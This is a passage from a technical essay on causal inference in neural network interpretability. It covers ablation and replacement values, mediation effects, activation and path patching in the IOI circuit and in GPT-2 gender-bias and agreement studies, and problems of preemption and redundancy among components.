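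Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a higher score, because some prompts produce enormous percentages. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of about this size, and wide variation among ordinary prompts too.

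Miller and colleagues argue that the true circuit is undefined until someone chooses an ablation, so these tests do not measure a single true circuit with varying accuracy. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program rather than trained, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. The model uses one of its connections only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. It doesn't count when the test replaces its value with the one from another input, because that changes nothing. Likewise, for IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes that decision for granted.

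This weakens one of Li and Janson's arguments for the optimized constant, which is that with this constant, the hand-built IOI circuit scores fairly close to the best circuit of its size. Under the other replacements they tried, automated searches found smaller circuits with about 85% lower loss. But the researchers who built the IOI circuit had also chosen a replacement value, so their circuit is not a neutral standard for comparing replacements.

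### States the network never reaches

A researcher can specify a replacement exactly and still put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Her claim about the intervention will be true but may reveal little about how the network normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use simple geometry to show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Matched prompts do not prevent this, because patching can still combine values from two natural runs into a state that no natural run produces.

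Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes to the activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would. The researchers did not test zero or mean ablation.

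Such a shift is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers. For instance, a later layer might respond only to whether a value is positive, so changing it from 2 to 7 makes no difference. Grant and colleagues show how a shift can mislead with a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is never active on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the answer to A. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, only the third unit becomes active, so the patch produces the expected answer by a route that the network never uses on natural inputs.

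A shift can also have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how far their interventions move activations in directions that later layers don't ignore, and to test the interventions in several contexts. In a small synthetic task, they trained a subspace method to keep patched activations close to natural ones. The distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that a smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

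### Whether variables are a matter of judgement

A sceptical argument from 2026 raises the more basic problem that causal inference cannot begin without well-defined variables, and its formal methods neither supply them nor show that they are the right ones. Researchers have to decide whether to study tokens, sentences or reasoning steps, and what counts as "truthfulness". On this view, the decision is unavoidably subjective, and each choice of variables excludes hypotheses that depend on different ones. More precise interventions don't settle what a variable means. The proposed remedy is to describe each variable in ordinary language, have people check samples by hand, and publish the labelling procedure as well as the code.

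No experiment can establish that a direction in a network deserves the word "honesty", since people use the word differently. But once someone has chosen a variable, some of its properties do not depend on their judgement. Spirtes and Scheines describe one world in which total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease and another in which it does not, and nobody's opinion changes either fact. In a network, a researcher can test whether a variable's effect is determinate by trying many activation changes that all count as setting it to the same value and checking whether the outputs agree. Exact transformations between causal models must meet a similar requirement. Checking answers by hand cannot replace this test, because people could agree perfectly about which answers are truthful even if the variable they have in mind corresponds to nothing in the network.

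For Pearl, another reason to prefer a variable is that its effects are stable across settings. That is why doctors talk about blood pressure and not only about the drugs that change it. Researchers still have to choose among the variables that pass such tests, based on what they want to explain.

This argument draws on Hernán, but interpretability researchers mostly discovered the problem for themselves. Zhang and Nanda cite Pearl's 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects, but not Spirtes and Scheines or Hernán. Miller and colleagues write ablation in Pearl's do notation without citing Pearl or Hernán. Li and Janson connect their work to a different part of statistics, the study of how much each variable matters to a prediction. Researchers adopted the notation more readily than the warnings about ill-defined treatments, and they learned of the ambiguity when their results disagreed. They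 could not have learned from the older papers which value to use, but they would have found a reason to report a range of effects instead of one number.

### What to report

"Head 9.6 matters for IOI" is too vague for anyone to repeat the experiment. A study should state:

- the replacement value and the prompts that supplied it, including how many there were, or the size of the noise, or the data and loss used to fit a constant;
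- what the researcher overwrote, at which token positions, and whether she started from the clean or the counterfactual prompt;
- the metric, the order of averaging, and the spread of results over individual prompts;
- how far the intervention moved activations from their natural range, and whether its effect held in other contexts;
- the result with at least one other replacement that suits the same question, and the full range if the results differ.

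## Measuring the effect that passes through one component

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher still has to say what the change in output measures. Epidemiologists face a similar question when a treatment works and they want to know how much of the benefit comes through an intermediate variable. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, give the example of an anti-smoking trial in which people who quit are less likely to have high blood pressure after a year and have fewer heart attacks in the year after that. The researchers want to know what fraction of the protection against heart attacks does not come through the effect on blood pressure.

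Researchers already had an answer for linear models, in which a treatment adds the same amount whatever the level of the mediator. In 1992, James Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland published definitions that also work when the treatment and the mediator modify each other's effects. Judea Pearl took up the problem in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Holding the mediator constant isolates a direct effect, but there is no variable that can be held constant to isolate an indirect effect. For this reason, Pearl's 2000 book had treated "indirect effect" as a term without operational meaning. In the 2001 paper, he defined it by keeping the treatment fixed and giving the mediator the value it would have had under the other treatment.

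### Five effects

Here x means treatment and x* means no treatment. Z(x) is the value the mediator takes under treatment, and Y(x, z) is the outcome when the treatment is x and the mediator is z. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them. A hypothetical patient takes aspirin only if she is given the drug. Her health would improve by 1 point with the drug alone, 2 points with aspirin alone and 5 points with both.

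| Effect | Meaning | Formula | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The drug, with whatever aspirin follows | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Controlled direct | The drug, with aspirin fixed at a chosen level z | Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z) | 1 without aspirin, 3 with it |
| Pure direct | The drug, with aspirin kept as it would be without the drug | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
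| Pure indirect | No drug, but the aspirin she would have taken with it | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total indirect | What the drug loses if aspirin returns to its untreated level | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) | 5 − 1 = 4 |

For a population, each effect is an average over people. The pure direct effect and the total indirect effect always add up to the total effect, which here is 1 + 4 = 5. The two pure effects add up to only 3 because neither includes the interaction, which is the extra benefit of taking the drug and aspirin together. The interaction matters most when components depend on one another.

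The names cause a lot of confusion. Robins and Greenland wrote of "pure" and "total" effects. Pearl renamed the pure direct effect the "natural direct effect", and his "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect. Vig and colleagues follow him. Other researchers use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) does this, using a definition from the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt, and points out that Vig and colleagues measured something else. For the patient above, a natural indirect effect of either 2 or 4 could be correct, depending on the definition.

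Pearl's paper also contains the total indirect effect, without naming it. One of his theorems is that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For this patient, that indirect effect is the result of taking away the aspirin while she stays on the drug, which lowers her score from 5 to 1. The indirect effect is therefore −4, and the total effect is 1 − (−4) = 5.

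### Why epidemiologists dispute the natural effects

A trial can measure the controlled direct effect by randomizing both the drug and the aspirin. The pure and total indirect effects are harder to measure because they combine two situations that no patient can be in at once. To give someone the drug together with the aspirin she would have taken without it, doctors would first have to see what she takes when untreated. Robins and Greenland pointed out that this would require testing the same people twice.

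An invented population shows what is at stake. Everyone who gets the drug also gets a headache and takes aspirin. Without the drug, half would get a headache anyway, and nobody can tell in advance which half. Nobody recovers without the drug. If everyone takes the drug and aspirin, half recover, and if everyone takes the drug without aspirin, half recover. These facts fit two very different possibilities:

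- The people who would take aspirin anyway are the ones who need it for the drug to work, and the drug works for everyone else only without aspirin. If the drug stopped causing headaches, everyone would recover. The pure direct effect is 100 percentage points.
- The match is the other way round. If the drug stopped causing headaches, nobody would recover, and the pure direct effect is zero.

Trials that randomize the drug, the aspirin or both give the same results in either case. They measure a total effect of 50 points but cannot determine how it divides.

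Pearl resolves this with an assumption. Within groups of people who share certain background characteristics, a person's response to a given combination of drug and aspirin must be independent of the aspirin she would have taken under the other treatment. In the simplest case, with no confounding, the pure direct effect is then

Σ_z [ E(Y | x, z) − E(Y | x*, z) ] P(z | x*)

This formula averages the controlled direct effects, weighting each level of aspirin by how common it is among untreated people. In the invented population it gives 50 points, which is wrong under both possibilities because the assumption fails in both.

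Richardson and Rotnitzky call the assumption "cross-world" because it relates quantities from two situations that no randomized experiment could observe together, so even a perfect trial could not test it. They see this as a departure from the principle that causal claims should reduce to claims about possible experiments, often summed up as "no causation without manipulation".

The natural effects still answer practical questions. A manufacturer may want to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches, and that is the pure direct effect. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, restate the natural direct effect as an intervention, without counterfactuals, but insist on an explanation of how to carry it out. In some cases a placebo could carry out the intervention, because it gives treated and untreated patients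 the same expectations. Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed a related compromise. If one ingredient of the drug acts on the disease and another causes the headaches, a trial could leave out the second. Pearl's formula would predict the result under two assumptions that the investigators would have to defend: the first ingredient does not affect aspirin use, and the second affects the disease only through aspirin.

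### Running a network in the combined state

A researcher can run a network in the combined state by saving an activation from one prompt and inserting it while the same network processes another. She observes the output directly, so she doesn't need the cross-world assumption. The equivalent in the invented population would be to learn how much aspirin each patient takes without the drug, then treat the same patient as if the first test had never happened.

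With the clean prompt as the treatment and the counterfactual prompt as no treatment, the procedure is:

1. Choose a pair of matched prompts, a component and a measure of the output, such as the logit difference.
2. Run the network on the clean prompt and save the component's activation and the output.
3. Do the same with the counterfactual prompt.
4. *Denoising*: run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with its clean value. All later computations use the new value. The rise above the ordinary counterfactual output is the pure indirect effect.
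5. *Noising*: run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the activation with its counterfactual value. The drop below the ordinary clean output is the total indirect effect.
6. Repeat this for many pairs and average the results.

If the patient's scores were logit differences, the output would be 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Denoising would raise the output from 0 to 2, so the pure indirect effect would be 2. Noising would lower it from 5 to 1, so the total indirect effect would be 4. The noised output would still be 1 above the counterfactual output, so the pure direct effect would be 1. One patched run is therefore enough to divide the total effect exactly into a direct and an indirect effect.

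"Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through the chosen component. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the output through the name movers, and this counts as part of their indirect effect. An effect that reaches the output through other heads, bypassing the S-inhibition heads, counts as direct. Didelez and colleagues use the word in the same relative sense. Separating the routes from a component to the output requires further interventions on particular paths.

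### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to prompts such as "The nurse said that", made from 17 templates and 169 professions. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, so an unbiased model would have a ratio of 1. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14.

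Vig and colleagues intervened on the text by replacing the profession with a word of the opposite gender to the stereotype, so "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman". With "The man said that", the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1. They expressed each effect as a proportional change, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the nurse prompt but set that neuron, at the position of the profession word, to its value from the man prompt.

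They called this the natural indirect effect, and it is the pure indirect effect if the edited prompt is the treatment. But the bias appears with the prompt "The nurse said that", so another researcher could reasonably call that the clean prompt. The same run would then be noising, and it would measure the total indirect effect, apart from sign and scaling. Researchers therefore have to state which prompt is the treatment.

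For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer prompts from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). Here the edit changed "she" to "he". They replaced only the attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, not the head's whole output, so a head that moved different information with the same weights would show no effect.

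They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from a reduced version with 82 million parameters to one with 1.5 billion, and five other language models of the period. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect on the profession prompts was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. On Winobias, the effect mostly grew with model size, from 0.12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest. These figures exclude prompts where the edit had a negative or weak effect. On all the Winobias prompts, the effect in GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

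The indirect effects were concentrated in a few attention heads in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads that a step-by-step search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Head 5.10, one of the strongest, attended to the person the stereotype would suggest. Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right, also had a few dominant heads. The results for BERT and similar models depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

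The neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. About 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to produce the full effect. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act synergistically, because the effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3.

Much of this gap could come from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, independently of the others, their separate effects would add up to 5, but their joint effect would be about 130, because together they would multiply the ratio by 1.05 to the power of 100. On the scale of the logit difference, these neurons would not interact. The comparison therefore does not establish synergy between neurons unless the gap also appears on a logarithmic scale.

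### The no-interaction assumption

In most of the GPT-2 results for heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in a nonlinear model and worked out when it should happen. With x for the edited prompt and x* for the original, the condition is

Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

The left side is the total indirect effect and the right side is the pure one. The condition, called no interaction in statistics, requires patching in either direction to give the same result. Vig and colleagues computed both sides for every head on every Winobias example. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation, so the two sides agreed well on average but not in every case.

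This evidence covers attention weights on prompts with small total effects, and small changes tend to combine additively even in a nonlinear system. The neuron results are not a comparable test, because replacing all the neurons at the profession word reproduces the edited prompt exactly, which makes the direct effect zero by definition.

Ban and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring the total indirect effect and using logarithms. With r for the ratio of the probabilities of two answers, their decomposition is

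log [ r(x) / r(x*) ] = log [ r(x) / r(x, Z(x*)) ] + log [ r(x, Z(x*)) / r(x*) ]

The terms on the right are the total indirect and pure direct effects. The equation holds for any network because r(x, Z(x*)) cancels, so the fact that the effects add up is not evidence that a component acts independently of the rest. Ban and colleagues used this method to study how models such as RoBERTa treat "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, and "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which may describe a joint effort. The neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the middle layers.

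### Subject–verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement has a clear right answer. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) gave models the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete", and compared the probabilities of "confuses" and "confuse". They then changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse. They sampled 300 prompts for each of several sentence structures, some with adverbs or phrases between the subject and the verb. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, far above those for gender bias.

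In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the pattern of indirect effects across layers depended on whether anything separated the subject from the verb. When the verb came immediately after the subject, the effects of the top neurons kept rising towards the last layers. With even one adverb between them, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues infer that these models have two mechanisms for agreement. XLNet showed the same pattern for all structures, which they suggest is because its training included many word orders.

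The design of the experiment could explain part of the difference in GPT-2. Finlayson and colleagues follow the approach of Vig and colleagues, who patched neurons at the position of the edited word. If Finlayson and colleagues also patched neurons at the subject's position, then in "The athlete" they patched the last token, where the model makes its prediction, and even the last layer could affect the verb directly. In "The athlete gently", attention would have to move information from "athlete" to "gently" before it could affect the verb. That can't happen after the last attention layer, so the architecture would make the effect fall to zero there, whatever mechanism the model used. The peak in the upper-middle layers would still show where the prediction stops depending on the information at the subject's position.

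### What mediation analysis added to ablation

Suppose a researcher sets a head to zero on the clean prompt and the logit difference falls from 5 to 3. This drop of 2 does not correspond to any of the five effects in the table, because the experiment changes the mediator without comparing two treatments. If she also set the head to zero on the counterfactual prompt and compared the outputs of the two ablated runs, she would have a controlled direct effect.

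Noising looks almost the same in code, but the replacement comes from a *reference input*, so anything the head does equally on both prompts cancels out.

The result also has a name and a formula. The formula specifies which prompt the rest of the network processes and which prompt supplies the activation, so another researcher can see that a denoising score of 2 and a noising score of 4 for the same head need not conflict. Papers use "natural indirect effect" inconsistently, which undoes some of this advantage, so those that give the formula are easier to compare.

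Finally, the total effect can be decomposed into the part that passes through the component and the part that bypasses it. A drop of 4 is 80% of a total effect of 5, but only 8% of a total effect of 50. An ablation score has no such total to compare it with. However, the decomposition covers only one component or one chosen set at a time, and shares computed separately for different heads need not add up to 100%.

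Most of the mediation literature concerns the assumptions needed to estimate these effects from incomplete data. Vig and colleagues needed little of this work because they could run the network in every state the definitions require.

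## Tracing an effect along particular paths

Patching an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit changes the name movers' queries, but it also changes what all later MLPs and other heads read from the residual stream. To show that the head works through the name movers, a researcher has to patch only the connection from the head to their queries.

Pearl's 2001 paper defined effects along particular paths by switching off connections instead of fixing variables. Suppose a law forbids employers from asking applicants their gender, and employers have no other way to find out. The law switches off the direct connection from gender to hiring, but gender can still affect hiring through qualifications. Fixing everyone's qualifications would instead block the effect through qualifications and leave the direct connection in place.

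To calculate a path-specific effect, the researcher chooses which connections stay active. Each variable receives the current value of a cause if the connection between them is active, and otherwise the value that the cause would have had without the treatment. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this modified model.

A model with four variables shows how this works:

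- W = A
- M = 2W
- Y = M + 3W

When A moves from 0 to 1, W rises to 1, M rises to 2 and Y rises from 0 to 5. The effect travels along two paths, A → W → M → Y and A → W → Y. To isolate the path through M, we calculate Y from the new M and the old W, which gives 2 + 3 × 0 = 2. For the path that skips M, we use the old M and the new W, which gives 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. The two effects add up to the total effect of 5.

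They no longer do so if Y multiplies its two inputs:

| What reaches Y | Y = M + 3W | Y = M × 3W |
|---|---|---|
| Old values along both paths | 0 | 0 |
| New value through M only | 2 | 0 |
| New value directly from W only | 3 | 0 |
| New values along both paths | 5 | 6 |

In the product version, neither path has any effect while the other carries its old value. If we start with A = 1 and send the old value down either path alone, Y falls from 6 to 0. The total effect is 6, but the path effects add up to 0 if we switch on each path by itself and to 12 if we switch off each path by itself.

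### The recanting witness

Isolating the path through M requires W to pass the value 1 to M and the value 0 directly to Y. Such a variable is called a *recanting witness*, like a witness who tells one story and then takes it back. According to Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, a variable is a recanting witness if the treatment affects it along an active path and it affects the outcome along both an active path and an inactive one.

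Pearl had noticed that data could not determine a path-specific effect in a graph of this shape, even when the random influences on different variables were independent. He left it to "inquisitive readers" to find out which path-specific effects can be determined. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) derived graphical conditions under which controlled experiments are enough to identify such an effect. According to Ogburn and VanderWeele, the 2005 paper's proof implies that in most settings the natural direct and indirect effects cannot be identified when there is a recanting witness.

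The difficulty arises because people respond differently to treatment. Suppose W is 1 for half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones, and we know for certain that M = 2W and Y = M × 3W. Two possibilities fit these facts:

- The treatment has no effect on W. Each patient has the same W with or without it, so combining the treated value (sent to M) with the untreated value (sent directly to Y) changes nothing. The effect along the path through M is 0.
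- The treatment reverses W in every patient. One of the two values is then always 0, so the product is always 0. Untreated patients have an average Y of 3, so the path effect is −3.

No trial can distinguish these cases, because a trial observes each patient's W under only one treatment. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops the idea of testing mediation by leaving out one ingredient of a drug, and proves that this approach is closely related to the counterfactual definitions except when there is a recanting witness. Leaving out an ingredient would not help here, because the two paths separate only after W.

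The problem does not arise in a network, because a researcher can save both values of W. The program uses W once to compute M and again to compute Y, and she can supply a different value each time.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that every component of a transformer faces a recanting witness, since the residual stream always carries information around it. They treat this as a reason to suspect that activation patching does not isolate a component's own contribution. But the problem depends on how later layers combine the two signals, not on the graph alone. W is a recanting witness in the sum version too, and there the effects add up exactly. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction disappears when the signals are added.

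### Path patching as a procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one attention head, the *sender*, affects a chosen *receiver*. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all activations.
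2. Do the same with the counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Hold every other head at its clean value, but recompute the MLPs. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the clean prompt once more and give the receiver the recorded input. Let everything after it respond normally.

The effect is how much the logit difference changes from the first run to the last. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 prompt pairs. Because the third run holds the other heads fixed, the sender's new value cannot reach the receiver through any of them.

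Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For the four-variable model, this gives

Y = 2a₁ + 3a₂

where a₁ feeds the path through M and a₂ feeds the direct one. A researcher then states which paths she thinks are important. These receive the clean input, and all the others receive the counterfactual input. If she is right, the output should stay the same.

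Suppose A is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and a researcher claims that only the path through M matters. The patched output is 2 instead of 5, an error of 3. Replacing the whole input would cause an error of 5, so her claim explains 1 − 3/5, or 40%, of the effect. The claim that only the direct path matters explains 60%. In the product version, each claim explains 0%.

Wang and colleagues therefore look for a large change when they patch a connection they suspect is important, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hope for no change when they patch everything they believe is unimportant. Wang and colleagues also report the change in the average logit difference, so rises on some prompts can cancel falls on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main measure avoids this by averaging the size of the error on each prompt.

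The stricter test showed that a well-known explanation of induction was incomplete. Induction is the behaviour by which a model completes "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text. In the simplest account, an early head records at each position which token came before it. A later induction head uses this record to find what followed the earlier "N", and copies it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer transformer without MLPs and found that its paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' contribution.

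They looked at where the account failed and added paths. Some of these paths let the heads use several recent tokens instead of one. Others covered a second behavior of one induction head, which makes words that have already appeared more likely to appear again, whatever came before them. The final version of the account explained 73.5%.

A high score would not prove that the chosen paths are the only ones involved. If a network decided by majority vote among identical components, any set of paths running through a majority of them would score 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a test of whether the paths are sufficient.

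### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found most of the IOI circuit by working backward from the logits, repeatedly looking for the heads that feed into the ones they had just found.

The first experiment used the final residual stream at the last token as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise, which identified them as negative name movers.

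Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that change the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads, stood out. When they patched all four connections together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues then asked which heads supply the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John". They found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. The induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John". They repeated the search with the induction heads' keys as the receiver and found the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. With the S-inhibition heads' keys as the receiver, they found three more heads with weaker or less regular attention patterns.

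Path patching located these connections but did not show what information they carry. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the complete outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference was normally 3.55. When the patched outputs had the wrong position for the first "John" but the right name, the difference fell to −0.99, so John now had the higher logit. With the right position and the wrong name, it fell only to 1.77. The heads evidently steer the name movers away from a position more than away from a name.

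The trace also depended on judgement about where to look. Wang and colleagues did not search for heads that affect the name movers' values, because the name movers seemed simply to copy names. They also did not search for heads that affect the keys at "Mary", because that name comes too early in the sentence for the position to hold much information about the task. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are not experiments, and the search would have missed any connections through these values and keys.

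### The number of paths and what to hold fixed

Some such selection is unavoidable because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through any of 12 heads in each attention layer or skip the layer, and it can pass through or skip each MLP. That makes 26¹² paths, or nearly 10¹⁷, even before counting token positions. Testing one connection at a time takes far less computation, but there are still about 28,500 connections from a head to the query, key or value input of a later head. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes attribution patching, which reduces the computation by using gradients to estimate the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Other researchers have extended it to connections.

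Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce computation by using the same counterfactual input for every path they patch, which lets them reuse saved results. This also affects their findings when paths cancel. Suppose one path adds x to the residual stream and another, through a head, adds −x. Patching either path alone changes the output, but patching both with the same input does not. The method therefore treats the pair as unimportant, although each path would look important if tested separately.

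A researcher also has to decide what to hold fixed. In the sum version of the four-variable model, with W as the sender and Y as the receiver, W has an effect of 3 on Y if she holds M at its old value and 5 if she recomputes it. Either could be called the "direct" effect, depending on whether M counts as part of the connection. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs, so a head's direct effect on the logits includes whatever later MLPs do with its output. If they had held the MLPs fixed, they would have measured a different effect and might have ranked the heads differently.

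### Path patching as repeated intervention, and its debt to Pearl

Geiger and colleagues restate path patching as a recursive interchange intervention. An ordinary interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. In the recursive kind, that value comes from a run in which the researcher has already intervened. For example, the receiver's input in the last run comes from the third run, in which the sender's value came from the counterfactual prompt. The general form has sender, receiver and frozen variables, while simpler versions have no frozen variables.

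Pearl claimed that fixing variables cannot express the switching of paths, but he allowed that a more detailed model might contain extra variables that make it possible. A transformer is such a model, because each head's query, key and value inputs are separate variables that a researcher can set.

The citations show a debt to mediation analysis, though part of it is indirect. Wang and colleagues built on the method that Vig and colleagues had taken from Pearl, but they do not cite Pearl. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite Pearl's 2001 paper and match their formula to his. Their patched output is the output of Pearl's modified model when the treatment travels only along the paths they call unimportant. Subtracting the clean output gives Pearl's path-specific effect. Neither group cites Avin and colleagues, whose conditions are about what experimenters can infer when they cannot run the same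 case twice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite Avin and colleagues for the recanting witness.

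## Handling components that depend on or replace one another

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in the IOI circuit, other heads took over part of the copying. A researcher who patches one head at a time sees only the output after any such compensation, so she may conclude that an important head does very little. Philosophers found the same problem with the idea that c causes e if e would not have happened without c.

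David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the theory's main difficulty with a case of *preemption*. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other holds his fire because he sees her shoot. If she had not fired, he would have, so the death does not depend on her shot, although her shot plainly caused it. In *overdetermination*, two causes both operate and each is sufficient. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

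Lewis dealt with preemption by looking for a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, because the second assassin has already stood down by then. The bullet in turn depends on the first assassin taking aim. Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test of any theory, since people have no clear judgement about such cases.

### What single interventions miss

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers inherited both problems when they adopted counterfactual interventions. Suppose a neuron's output cannot exceed 10, and two earlier neurons each add 9 to it. Removing either one lowers the output from 10 to 9, while removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters.

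Backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss only its backup, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup would hide both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, are not very worried about this because backups seem to compensate only partly. They cite McGrath and colleagues' work on the "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a model restored about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. The remaining 30% is usually big enough to notice.

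Mueller argues that accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable would bias the findings, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. He also considers the objection that effects in a network come in degrees, which leaves room for partial causes. But researchers usually apply a cut-off and treat everything below it as irrelevant. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have effects in the same direction, those effects usually add up, and each can still be detected.

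Lewis's chains of dependence are hard to apply to networks, because each step can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker and he ducks and survives, his survival depends on his ducking and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component can affect a later one that affects the output, yet removing the early component may leave the output unchanged.

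Mueller found a gap of this kind in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. A feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence appeared in the circuit with no inputs, because the search had kept only components that affected the final prediction. When he ran the search again with that feature as the target, he found features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. He also found features for citations, which may only reflect the texts he used. Keeping every local dependence would make a circuit unreadable, so he recommends keeping some and using more varied data to decide which.

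### Two gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the counterfactual prompt. An OR gate outputs 1 if either is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
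| Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect of A | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect, bypassing A | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

Noising misses both inputs of the OR gate, since the other input keeps the output at 1. Denoising misses both inputs of the AND gate, since one restored input is not enough. In each column, the effects satisfy

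total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for OR and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for AND. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, introduced this way of dividing an effect into three parts.

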